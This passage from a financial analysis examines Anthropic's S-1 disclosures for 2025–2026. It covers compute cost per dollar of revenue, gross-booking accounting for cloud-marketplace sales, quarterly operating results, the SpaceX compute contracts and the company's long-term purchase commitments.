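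The rise in gross margin from 12% to 85% accounts for about half of the fall in the compute ratio. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the ratio fell from $2.01 to 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Serving costs fell from about 88 cents to 15, and research costs from $1.13 to 40 cents, so each accounts for about 73 cents of the drop. Research costs per dollar fell because they were spread over more revenue.

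This doesn't mean a token became 83% cheaper to serve. Customers may have moved to models with higher margins, and machines that were partly idle in early 2025 were fully used a year later. SemiAnalysis credits newer hardware, better software and more capable models for the gain, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

许 reports, citing the S-1, that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces, mainly Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex. A company that already rents servers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill. Amazon collects the money, keeps a cut and passes on the rest.

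Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud partner's cut under sales and marketing, according to Futurum. This is called gross booking. Under net booking, a company records only the share it receives. Which method US accounting rules allow depends on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. Anthropic regards itself as the provider and the clouds as distribution channels. OpenAI takes the opposite view of Microsoft's sales through its Azure cloud and counts only its own share, about 20 cents per dollar.

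Futurum's description dates from June, before the public filing, but the nearly unchanged first-quarter revenue suggests that Anthropic kept the same method.

The choice affects both the compute ratio and the gross margin, by different amounts. The table below recalculates the first half of 2026, assuming that sales handled by partners were 48% of revenue and that partners keep 20% of those sales. The 20% is only for illustration, because the actual percentages vary by partner.

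| Treatment of the partner's cut | Revenue | Compute ratio | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price as revenue, cut in sales and marketing (Anthropic's method) | $16.3 billion | 55 cents | 85% |
| Only Anthropic's share as revenue | $14.7 billion | 61 cents | 84% |
| Full price as revenue, cut in cost of revenue | $16.3 billion | 55 cents | 76% |

Booking revenue net of the cut would raise the compute ratio by 6 cents but barely change the gross margin, because direct costs are small compared with either revenue figure. Moving the cut into cost of revenue would leave the ratio at 55 cents but lower the gross margin by about 10 points. Operating profit is the same in all three cases because the cut is subtracted in each.

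The lowest margin in the table is defensible because a partner's cut grows with every sale, just as serving costs do. An investor who wants to know how much an extra dollar of cloud sales brings in should therefore subtract it. However, companies commonly treat sales commissions as a selling expense, and Anthropic's treatment is publicly known.

Critics have concentrated on the revenue figure. Futurum says gross booking inflates Anthropic's headline numbers relative to companies that book net. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's "real" revenue might be $25 billion to $35 billion a year when the company was announcing a run rate of $47 billion. Most of that reduction comes from excluding revenue linked to Amazon and Google, which are Anthropic's investors as well as its suppliers and sales channels. He put that revenue at 15% to 30% of the total. Switching to net booking would lower $47 billion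 only to about $42 billion, given a 20% cut on 48% of sales. But the exclusion also removes sales to real customers, such as a bank that buys Claude through Bedrock and is invoiced by Amazon.

Rolfes also worried that gross booking could hide a decline in what existing customers are worth to Anthropic. If a customer spends $100 in both years and the partner's cut rises from $20 to $25, reported revenue is unchanged, but Anthropic receives 6% less. This can happen, but the effect is small next to the growth in the S-1, which shows existing customers spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Even if partners had raised their cut from 20% to 30% on all of those sales, the amount Anthropic received would still have grown almost eightfold.

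Evans (2026) draws the same distinction between Anthropic's gross figures and OpenAI's net ones, but dismisses the idea that the revenue is invented, since that would be securities fraud. The dispute is about how much of a real sale should count as revenue.

### OpenAI and ordinary software companies

Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its total costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. The Information reports the gross margins.

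| 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.585 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Gross margin | 40% (forecast in December) | 33% |
| Earlier forecast of gross margin | 50% | 46% |
| Sales through cloud partners | Full price | Own share only |

Both companies missed their forecasts by at least 10 points. OpenAI's margin also fell, from 40% in 2024, because its server costs grew faster than its revenue.

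Some of the seven-point gap between the companies may come from differences in accounting. OpenAI received $303 million of its revenue from Microsoft. If all of that was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales, customers paid about $1.5 billion in total. If OpenAI had booked the full amount as revenue and Microsoft's part as a sales and marketing expense, its gross margin would have been about 39% instead of 33%. On these assumptions, 39% is an upper limit, because part of Microsoft's share presumably pays for servers and would belong in cost of revenue.

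Free users make the comparison even harder. OpenAI has a huge number of them, and the SemiAnalysis group says the cost of serving them lowers its overall margin. We can't compare the two companies' margins on the same basis without knowing where Anthropic books the cost of its own free users. There is also no OpenAI figure for 2026 to compare with the 85%.

OpenAI's accounts provide another test of the 44% inference. Close to half of its costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That is $1.30 per dollar of revenue. Treating the whole amount as compute and subtracting it from revenue would give a gross margin of −30%, compared with the reported 33%. The subtraction understates gross margin for any AI company that spends heavily on research.

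Lauricella puts the gross margins of the established software companies Microsoft and ServiceNow at around 70%. Rolfes told him that Anthropic would need a margin of about that size to afford the computing capacity it has committed to buy. By the S-1's figures, Anthropic's margin was already 85%, but that doesn't make it a more profitable business than Microsoft.

The reason is the size of Anthropic's research spending, which, including pay, was about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that from the gross margin leaves 25 cents for sales, administration and profit. A hypothetical software company with a 70% gross margin that spends 20 cents per dollar on research would have 50 cents left. A conventional software company can also cut back on research for a year and keep most of its customers.

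A price cut also affects the two measures very differently. Before the S-1, Cordle argued in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that high token prices drive Anthropic's customers away, while low ones would collapse its revenue. If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same usage in the first half of 2026, its gross margin would have fallen from 85% to about 71%, still as high as Microsoft's. But its compute ratio would have doubled to $1.10, so revenue would no longer have covered the compute bill.

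## Why did the second quarter bring an operating profit?

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after a loss of about $1.67 billion in the first. Revenue more than doubled, while compute costs and all other costs each rose by about two thirds. The fall in compute costs per dollar of revenue accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement in operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue). Anthropic would have made another loss if either compute costs or its other costs had grown as fast as revenue.

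### From loss to profit

Parekh and Nolan both report a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. The S-1 shows an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, so the first-quarter loss must have been $1.667 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the second-quarter result the company's first operating profit.

The table divides each quarter's costs into compute and everything else. A dagger marks calculated figures.

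| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.731 billion | $11.555 billion | +144% |
| Compute expense | $3.385 billion† | $5.560 billion† | +64% |
| All other operating costs | $3.013 billion† | $5.021 billion† | +67% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.667 billion† | $0.974 billion | +$2.641 billion† |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 71.5 cents† | 48.1 cents† | −23.4 cents |
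| Other costs per dollar of revenue | 63.7 cents† | 43.5 cents† | −20.2 cents |
| Operating margin | −35.2%† | 8.4%† | +43.7 points |

Anthropic spent $1.35 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter and 92 cents in the second. Lower compute costs per dollar of revenue accounted for about 23 points of the 44-point rise in the operating margin, and lower other costs per dollar accounted for about 20. Each additional dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of compute costs and 29 cents of other costs, which left 39 cents of profit.

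If Anthropic had run up its second-quarter costs on first-quarter revenue, it would have lost about $5.9 billion.

### The other costs

The published breakdowns of the S-1 give costs for the half-year, not for each quarter. Operating costs for the six months were $16.98 billion (revenue plus the operating loss). Research and development, including researchers' pay, was $9.74 billion, and cost of revenue was $2.4 billion. The remaining $4.8 billion, or about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, went to sales, marketing and administration.

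Part of that $4.8 billion went to the cloud marketplaces that sell Claude. Cape Fear Advisors confirm that the S-1 counts the marketplaces' fees as an expense. At the illustrative 20% rate used earlier, applied to 48% of revenue, the fees would be about $1.6 billion. Because the fees rise with sales, they can't explain why other costs fell relative to revenue unless the cloud companies took a smaller cut or handled a smaller share of sales.

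Staff pay is a better explanation, because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its headcount. Cape Fear Advisors found that headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Quarterly revenue grew about 59-fold over the same period, from $197 million. Anthropic doesn't need three times as many employees to serve a customer whose agents use three times as many tokens.

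### What if compute had cost more?

To see how much of the profit depended on the compute ratio, we can change the ratio and keep the quarter's actual revenue and other costs:

operating profit = revenue − (compute ratio × revenue) − other costs

| Compute per dollar of revenue | Second-quarter operating profit or loss (derived) |
|---|---|
| 71.5 cents (first-quarter ratio) | −$1.73 billion |
| 56.5 cents (break-even) | zero |
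| 56 cents (May projection) | $0.06 billion |
| 48.1 cents (actual) | $0.97 billion |

If compute had cost Anthropic as much per dollar of revenue as in the first quarter, the company would have lost slightly more than it did then, despite having more than twice the revenue. At the 56 cents per dollar it projected in May, it would have roughly broken even. The actual cost was 8 cents per dollar lower than projected. Each cent was worth about $116 million, so this difference accounts for nearly all of the reported profit.

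The fall in compute costs would not have produced an operating profit by itself either. If other costs had stayed at 63.7 cents per dollar of revenue while compute fell to 48.1 cents, Anthropic would have lost about $1.4 billion.

These calculations treat revenue as fixed, which is reasonable if the extra compute would have gone to research. Extra compute for serving customers would probably have brought in some revenue, and the result would have been better than the table shows.

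### Three measures of profit

The $974 million operating profit follows standard US accounting, which counts every operating cost. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable charges. That margin was 19% in the second quarter, according to Nolan, or about $2.2 billion. Anthropic's May projection of $559 million also left out stock-based pay.

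| Measure | Second-quarter profit | Share of revenue | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard operating profit | $974 million | 8%† | None |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.2 billion† | 19% | Stock-based pay, non-cash charitable charges |
| May projection | $559 million | 5%† | Stock-based pay |

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $2.2 billion was almost four times the $559 million it had projected. The unadjusted profit of $974 million was about three quarters above the projection, but it is less comparable because it deducts a large cost that the projection leaves out. About $0.66 billion of the $1.6 billion difference between the adjusted profit and the projection came from higher revenue, and $0.54 billion came from lower compute spending. The remaining $0.44 billion came from other costs, though some of that may reflect a difference in definition if the May projection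 counted charitable charges as a cost.

The standard and adjusted figures differ by about $1.2 billion. Subtracting that from the projected $559 million gives a loss of roughly $0.7 billion, or somewhat less if the projection already included the charitable charges. Anthropic would therefore probably have reported an operating loss in its S-1 if the quarter had gone exactly as planned in May. The "first operating profit" that investors heard about in May was based on a more generous measure than the one in the filing.

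The adjusted figures also help break down the other costs. Parekh gives adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half, which implies an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter. The adjustment therefore removes costs of about $1.1 billion in the first quarter and $1.2 billion in the second.

| Cost per dollar of revenue (derived) | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
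| Compute | 72 cents | 48 cents | −23 cents |
| Stock-based pay and charitable charges | about 23 cents | about 11 cents | about −12 cents |
| All remaining costs | about 41 cents | about 33 cents | about −8 cents |

The first-quarter figures in the last two rows could be off by a couple of cents because the published adjusted figures are rounded. More than half of the 20-point improvement in other costs seems to have come from stock-based pay and charitable charges, which barely grew in dollars.

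Compute is therefore more important to the adjusted result. It accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the adjusted margin from roughly −13% to 19%.

The standard figure better shows whether Anthropic made money in the quarter, because it includes stock-based pay as an expense. The adjusted figure is more useful for checking the May projection.

### The $80.7 billion net loss

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a far larger number, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Almost none of it came from running the business:

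| First half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$0.693 billion |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | −$72.388 billion |
| Revaluation of agreements to issue notes | about −$8.8 billion |
| Interest, taxes and all other items, net | about +$1.1 billion† |
| Net loss | −$80.748 billion |

EconoTimes gives the exact amounts, and Parekh gives the $8.8 billion figure. The remainder is a positive $1.1 billion, probably mostly interest on Anthropic's cash.

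A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can convert the loan into ten shares, each worth $10. If the share price rises to $25, the note is worth $250, and a company that carries the note at its current value has to record a $150 loss. The company records this loss without paying anyone $150, and its customers and computing bills stay the same. If the share price had fallen, the company could have recorded a gain.

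Sacra reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, about as steeply as the share price in this example. In the first half of the previous year, Anthropic had a net loss of $13.0 billion but an operating loss of only $2.1 billion.

The revaluation matters to shareholders because noteholders get shares for less than they are now worth, which shrinks the other owners' portion of the company. Mowshowitz argues that the notes have effectively been converted already. If so, the loss records something investors have already taken into account. In either case, the loss concerns who owns Anthropic and doesn't show whether customers pay enough to cover its costs.

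Parekh also quotes a first-half loss of about $8.4 billion. This excludes the $72.4 billion revaluation but includes the $8.8 billion one, so it is not the underlying loss. Without either revaluation, Anthropic would have made a net profit of about $0.4 billion in the half-year because of the interest and other items.

### Cash from operations

Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, but its operating cash flow was positive. Operating cash flow, which is the money received from customers minus the money spent running the business, was $3.9 billion, according to Parekh, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier.

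About $2.3 billion of the $4.6 billion gap between the two figures is stock-based pay and charitable charges, which reduce operating profit without using cash. Interest income may explain about another $1 billion. The rest probably comes from depreciation and the timing of payments, such as customers paying in advance or Anthropic paying suppliers after using their machines.

The positive cash flow makes it less likely that the quarter's profit came from optimistic bookkeeping. A company that books sales its customers never pay for can report a profit, but it won't collect the cash. Timing could still have helped, because a large prepayment raises cash flow before the company has done the work. The cash flow figure also covers half a year, so it doesn't show how much cash arrived in the second quarter, and it excludes equipment purchases, which were fairly small at $482 million.

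Anthropic's bank balance also shows that it can't have lost $80.7 billion in cash in six months. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion of the money it raised.

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow. Under standard accounting, Anthropic was profitable in the second quarter but not in the first half as a whole.

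### Did cheap SpaceX capacity create the profit?

The most serious challenge to the profit concerns Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. The Star's *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly* (2026) covered both the contract's price and the profit projection, which became public on 20 May. According to SpaceX's IPO filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was still "ramping". The full term would cost nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), though either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice.

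Analytics Drift called the second-quarter profit "conditional". It argued that Anthropic was projecting its first profit for a quarter in which its biggest bill was discounted for two of the three months, May and June. On this view, the quarter was profitable because SpaceX postponed part of the bill.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that Anthropic paid it about $1.52 billion in the second quarter. A "Customer B", which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*), and SpaceX's total revenue was $7.8 billion (Pawar, 2026, *SpaceX Q2 2026 Earnings*). Two months at the full fee would have cost Anthropic $2.5 billion.

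The difference is about $0.98 billion, almost exactly the size of Anthropic's operating profit. If all of it was a discount, paying the full fee would have eliminated that profit and raised Anthropic's compute costs to about 56.6 cents per dollar of revenue.

That is the upper limit, because Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May and so probably didn't have the machines for all of May. Counting from that date, the full fee would have been about $2.3 billion and the difference about $0.78 billion. These amounts all assume that SpaceX's revenue from Anthropic equals Anthropic's expense for the same quarter, but the two companies may record the payments at different times.

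| Share of the difference that was a discount | Extra cost at the full fee | Operating profit without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | zero | $0.97 billion |
| Half, counting two full months | $0.49 billion | $0.48 billion |
| All, counting from 6 May | $0.78 billion | $0.20 billion |
| All, counting two full months | $0.98 billion | about zero |

### A discount, or fewer chips?

SpaceX's filing can be read in two ways. Quartz took the filing to mean that SpaceX would discount the payments while it was bringing the capacity online. The fee may instead have been lower only because SpaceX had not yet supplied all the chips, in which case Anthropic paid the normal price for what it received.

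At least part of the reduction appears to have been for missing capacity. Anthropic's announcement in May covered Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's final prospectus in June also included capacity at a second site, Colossus II, for a total of about 325,000 chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At the full fee, each chip costs about $3,850 a month, or $5.27 an hour. At that price, $1.52 billion would pay for about 215,000 chips from 6 May to the end of June, which is close to the number at Colossus 1 alone.

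That is close to the number of chips in Colossus 1, so Anthropic may have paid roughly the normal price for the first data centre and started paying for the second as it came online. The match could be a coincidence, since the chips at the two sites may not be equally valuable and neither company has published how many were running each week. If Anthropic had all 325,000 chips from the start, it got a discount of about a third.

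Accounting rules also give this reading some support. When a lease has lower early payments, US rules generally require both companies to spread the reduction over the lease term. A pure discount would then have left SpaceX's second-quarter revenue from Anthropic closer to the full rate. But the rule may not apply in this form, because the contract might count as a service and the 90-day exit makes the length of its term unclear for accounting purposes.

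If the fee was reduced because chips were missing, Anthropic would also have received more capacity by paying the full fee. It was limiting its customers' use in the spring, so it could probably have sold some of that capacity. The zero in the table's last row is calculated as if the extra $0.98 billion would have brought in no revenue.

Even then, Anthropic would have gone from losing 35 cents per dollar of revenue to breaking even, about four fifths of the actual improvement. Its adjusted operating profit would still have been about $1.2 billion. SpaceX's reduced fee could explain why the standard result was above zero, but not why it was $2.6 billion better than in the first quarter.

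The critics had better reason to doubt that the profit would last. At $1.25 billion a month, the original contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter, about $2.2 billion more than Anthropic appears to have paid SpaceX in the second quarter. That increase equals 19 cents per dollar of second-quarter revenue, more than twice the operating margin. Anthropic therefore needed much more revenue, or savings elsewhere, to stay profitable, and it returned to an operating loss in the third quarter.

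## Why did the ratio rise again in the third quarter, and where could it go?

Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 because its compute spending grew by 77% and its revenue by only 47%. Anthropic attributes the rise to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Price cuts added about 2 cents, and extra research or idle machines probably contributed too. Future changes in the ratio depend mostly on revenue, because Anthropic has committed to pay about $70 billion, nearly all of it for compute, in the year to September 2027.

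### From profit to loss

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after its first operating profit in the second.

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.555 billion | $16.956 billion | +47% |
| Compute expense | $5.560 billion† | $9.863 billion | +77% |
| Donation matching | – | $2.0 billion | – |
| All other operating costs | $5.021 billion† | $5.660 billion† | +13%† |
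| Operating profit or loss | $0.974 billion | −$0.567 billion | −$1.541 billion† |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −4 points |

According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed the loss "primarily" to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, which used no cash, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, almost the same margin as in the second quarter. If it had still taken the charges but kept compute at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the profit would have been about $1.1 billion.

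The adjusted operating margin excludes the donation charges, so it better reflects the effect of compute. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic as attributing the fall in this margin mainly to the short-term compute. The margin fell by only 4 or 5 points, although compute costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue, because other costs fell from about 33 cents to 27. Adjusted operating profit rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.463 billion.

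Operating cash flow also stayed positive in the third quarter, at about $2.7 billion. That is Sacra's figure of $6.6 billion for the first nine months minus the first-half figure.

### How expensive was the short-term compute?

Anthropic buys capacity under short commitments when demand exceeds its long-term supply. It writes that this capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments", but it doesn't give either price. A rough estimate starts with what compute would have cost at the second-quarter ratio:

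compute at the second-quarter ratio: 0.481 × $16.956 billion = $8.16 billion

excess: $9.86 billion − $8.16 billion = $1.70 billion

long-term price of the short-term capacity: $5.0 billion − $1.7 billion = $3.3 billion

short-term price relative to long-term: $5.0 billion ÷ $3.3 billion = 1.5

If price alone explains why the ratio rose, short-term capacity cost about 1.5 times as much as long-term capacity. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

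| Assumption | Short-term price relative to long-term (derived) |
|---|---|
| Price explains the whole rise | 1.5 times |
| Extra research or idle machines explain half of it | 1.2 times |
| Price cuts explain $600 million of missing revenue | 1.4 times |
| The ratio would otherwise have fallen to 45 cents | 1.8 times |
| The second quarter already included $1.5 billion of equally expensive capacity | 2.6 times |

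The fourth assumption is based on Anthropic's statement that its underlying compute efficiency improved during the quarter. The last uses an estimate, based on SpaceX's accounts, of what Anthropic paid SpaceX in the second quarter. If SpaceX's capacity was already expensive then, 48 cents is too high a starting point, and the price difference must be larger to explain the rise.

Higher machine prices could explain the whole increase only if Anthropic would have bought almost as much research capacity anyway. In the first half of the year, serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. On machines that cost 1.5 times as much, it would cost about 22 cents. At that rate, serving the customers behind the third quarter's additional $5.4 billion of revenue would have taken about $1.2 billion of compute, even if Anthropic had used only short-term machines. That leaves about $3.1 billion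 of the $4.3 billion increase in compute spending for research and idle machines.

Customer demand can still be the reason for the purchase. When Anthropic moves machines from research to serving customers, it has to rent others to keep its research going. Paying 22 cents to earn a dollar is also much better than turning the customer away. But new machines may take weeks to become fully productive, and Anthropic pays for them in the meantime.

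Anthropic doesn't name the supplier of the short-term compute. SpaceX received $5.028 billion in the third quarter from Customer B, which is apparently Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this matches the amount for Anthropic's short-term compute, but that neither company's filing connects the two.

### Price cuts and competition

Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With that revenue and the same usage, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, compute would have cost about 56 cents per dollar of revenue, and the operating loss would have been almost exactly zero. This calculation overstates the effect, because some customers would have used Claude less at the old prices.

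Anthropic cut its list price per token by 20% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, and by a third between the Sonnet 4 series and Sonnet 5.5. To earn the same revenue from each line, it has to sell 25% more Opus tokens and 50% more Sonnet tokens. Cheaper serving can offset the price cuts for the serving part of the bill, but research costs stay the same and take a larger share of each dollar of revenue.

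Price cuts on new models also affect most of Anthropic's revenue within months. According to 许, SemiAnalysis estimates that about 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Any cut that took effect partway through the third quarter will lower revenue for the whole of the fourth.

According to Sacra, OpenAI has been cutting its prices for developers aggressively. In mid-August its cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that token counts don't translate directly into spending, and an Opus token costs far more than a Luna token. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek add pressure by publishing models that anyone can run. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model on one of Moonshot's.

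Some customers are leaving for other reasons. Sacra, citing Forbes, notes that the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

In the SemiAnalysis discussion that 许 describes, the analysts argued that OpenAI may have to compete on price for a long time if it can't regain the lead in quality. They presented this as good for Anthropic, but a large competitor with low prices would also limit what Anthropic can charge for routine work, where customers don't need the best model.

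### The SpaceX contracts

Anthropic is about to spend much more with SpaceX. The June terms were $1.25 billion a month. By October, new and amended agreements had raised that to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Anthropic expects full delivery in December. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the earliest exits would be in early April and at the end of May.

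At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as its entire third-quarter compute expense. This will raise the ratio unless revenue grows enough, or other compute costs fall enough, to offset it.

The short notice period lets Anthropic leave if demand weakens, but it also exposes the company to a price increase. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX could cancel during a shortage and offer the same machines at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. At double the price, Anthropic would pay another $9.3 billion a quarter, or about 46 cents per dollar of revenue at October's sales level.

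His argument assumes that newly elected US governors will slow the construction of data centres. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the clause could also work against SpaceX, whose revenue will fall if computing becomes plentiful and cheap. Anthropic could also respond to a huge increase by giving up some of the machines and slowing its research. SpaceX's threat would be strongest if Anthropic were using most of them to serve customers.

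### The fourth quarter so far

The latest figure for the fourth quarter predates Anthropic's share sale in November. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), an article about the second S-1 amendment, reports run-rate revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, up roughly 14% from about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the latest 28 days of usage charges by 13 and one month of subscriptions by 12, then adding the two. One strong month can therefore raise it a lot. Anthropic also warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

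An $81 billion run rate is about $6.75 billion a month. If sales stay at that level, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $20.2 billion, 19% more than in the third quarter. If monthly sales grow another 14% in each of November and December, it will be about $23.2 billion, 37% more than in the third quarter.

The table combines these amounts with a rough estimate of compute costs. The estimate assumes that Anthropic pays SpaceX the third-quarter monthly average in October and November and the full $3.1 billion in December, for a total of about $6.5 billion. All the ratios are derived.

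| Fourth-quarter revenue | Other compute unchanged | Other compute up 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $20.2 billion | 56 cents | 61 cents |
| $23.2 billion | 49 cents | 53 cents |

If Customer B is Anthropic, compute from other suppliers grew by about 20% in the third quarter, so the right-hand column is more realistic. The SpaceX estimate is probably low, because the monthly fee should rise as machines arrive. The ratio seems most likely to fall between the low 50s and the low 60s in cents per dollar of revenue. A return to 48 cents would require faster revenue growth or a pause in other compute spending.

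InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis* reported on 22 November that Anthropic had not announced a date for its first results as a public company. The analysis gives late February 2027 as a guess, which is just the report's date plus 90 days.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with chips that it leases in dedicated facilities, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini explains that partners find the land and power, run the data centres and lease the compute to Anthropic. The lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year once all the leases have begun.

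Anthropic secures data centre space early and commits to particular chips later, when it knows better what it needs. It says this lets it "backfill" the short-term compute as its own facilities open. If SpaceX capacity costs 1.5 times as much as its replacement, as estimated, replacing all of it would cut the quarterly cost from $9.3 billion to $6.2 billion and lower the compute ratio by about 15 cents at October's sales level.

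The saving depends on keeping the chips busy. Suppose a chip costs $1.50 an hour on a short contract and $1 an hour on a five-year lease. If Anthropic needs the leased chip only half the time, each useful hour costs $2, and the short contract would have been cheaper. At these prices, the long lease is cheaper only if Anthropic uses the chip more than two thirds of the time.

Some of the obligations last much longer than the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes power agreements of up to 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the facilities and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

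Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told clients that Anthropic had used its capital efficiently but that controlling its computing directly would test that efficiency, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

### About $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to about $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from the 10 November amendment.

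| Commitments | 2 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |
| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Expected from 2031 (derived) | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion |

Anthropic may not have to pay the full total, because about $213.8 billion of the 2 November figure comes from agreements that one side can terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier getting financing or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility.

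These conditions hardly reduce what Anthropic owes in the near term. Cape Fear Advisors found that only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls within the first twelve months. Nearly all the rest comes after September 2027, several months after SpaceX could take back its machines. If suppliers can't borrow the money to build, Anthropic will owe less but may need expensive short-term capacity for longer.

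The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

Some compute contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it uses less capacity than it ordered, but many of its customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. If revenue had been 20% lower in the third quarter and the compute bill the same, the ratio would have been 73 cents.

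Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June. That would cover about a fifth of the payments due over the following twelve months. Kahn reports that the company has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that give them cheaper tokens in return for fixed minimum spending. These contracts make revenue more predictable, but the discounts raise the compute ratio.

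The five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and about 21% in the third quarter. Losing an average-sized customer from that group would have cut Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by roughly 4% and, if compute spending had stayed the same, raised the ratio by 2 or 3 cents.

Anthropic has plenty of money to get through a bad year. Sacra estimates that at the end of September, before the share sale, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the payments due in the next twelve months.

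### How much revenue does Anthropic need?

Cape Fear Advisors calculated two revenue paths for the year to September 2027. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion. If growth slows, on their second path, it will total $81.7 billion. The lower total fits quarterly growth rates of about 15%, 5%, 2% and 1%, with the rate falling each quarter by the same proportion as it did in the third quarter of 2026.

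The ratios in the table are approximate. They use the $70.7 billion of committed payments as the year's compute expense, but payments and accounting expenses don't always fall in the same period, and Anthropic may buy more capacity than it has committed to.

| Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Growth per quarter (derived) | Compute ratio (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| $81.7 billion (slowdown) | 15%, falling to 1% | 87 cents |
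| $89 billion (adjusted break-even) | 11% | 79 cents |
| $122 billion | 25% | 58 cents |
| $147 billion | 34% | 48 cents |
| $193.6 billion (third-quarter pace) | 47% | 37 cents |

The break-even row assumes that the non-compute costs counted in adjusted profit stay at their third-quarter level, about $18.5 billion a year. On the slowdown path, Anthropic would make an adjusted loss of about $7.5 billion. It could easily cover that loss, but investors who bought shares in a fast-growing company would see 87 cents of each dollar of revenue go to compute.

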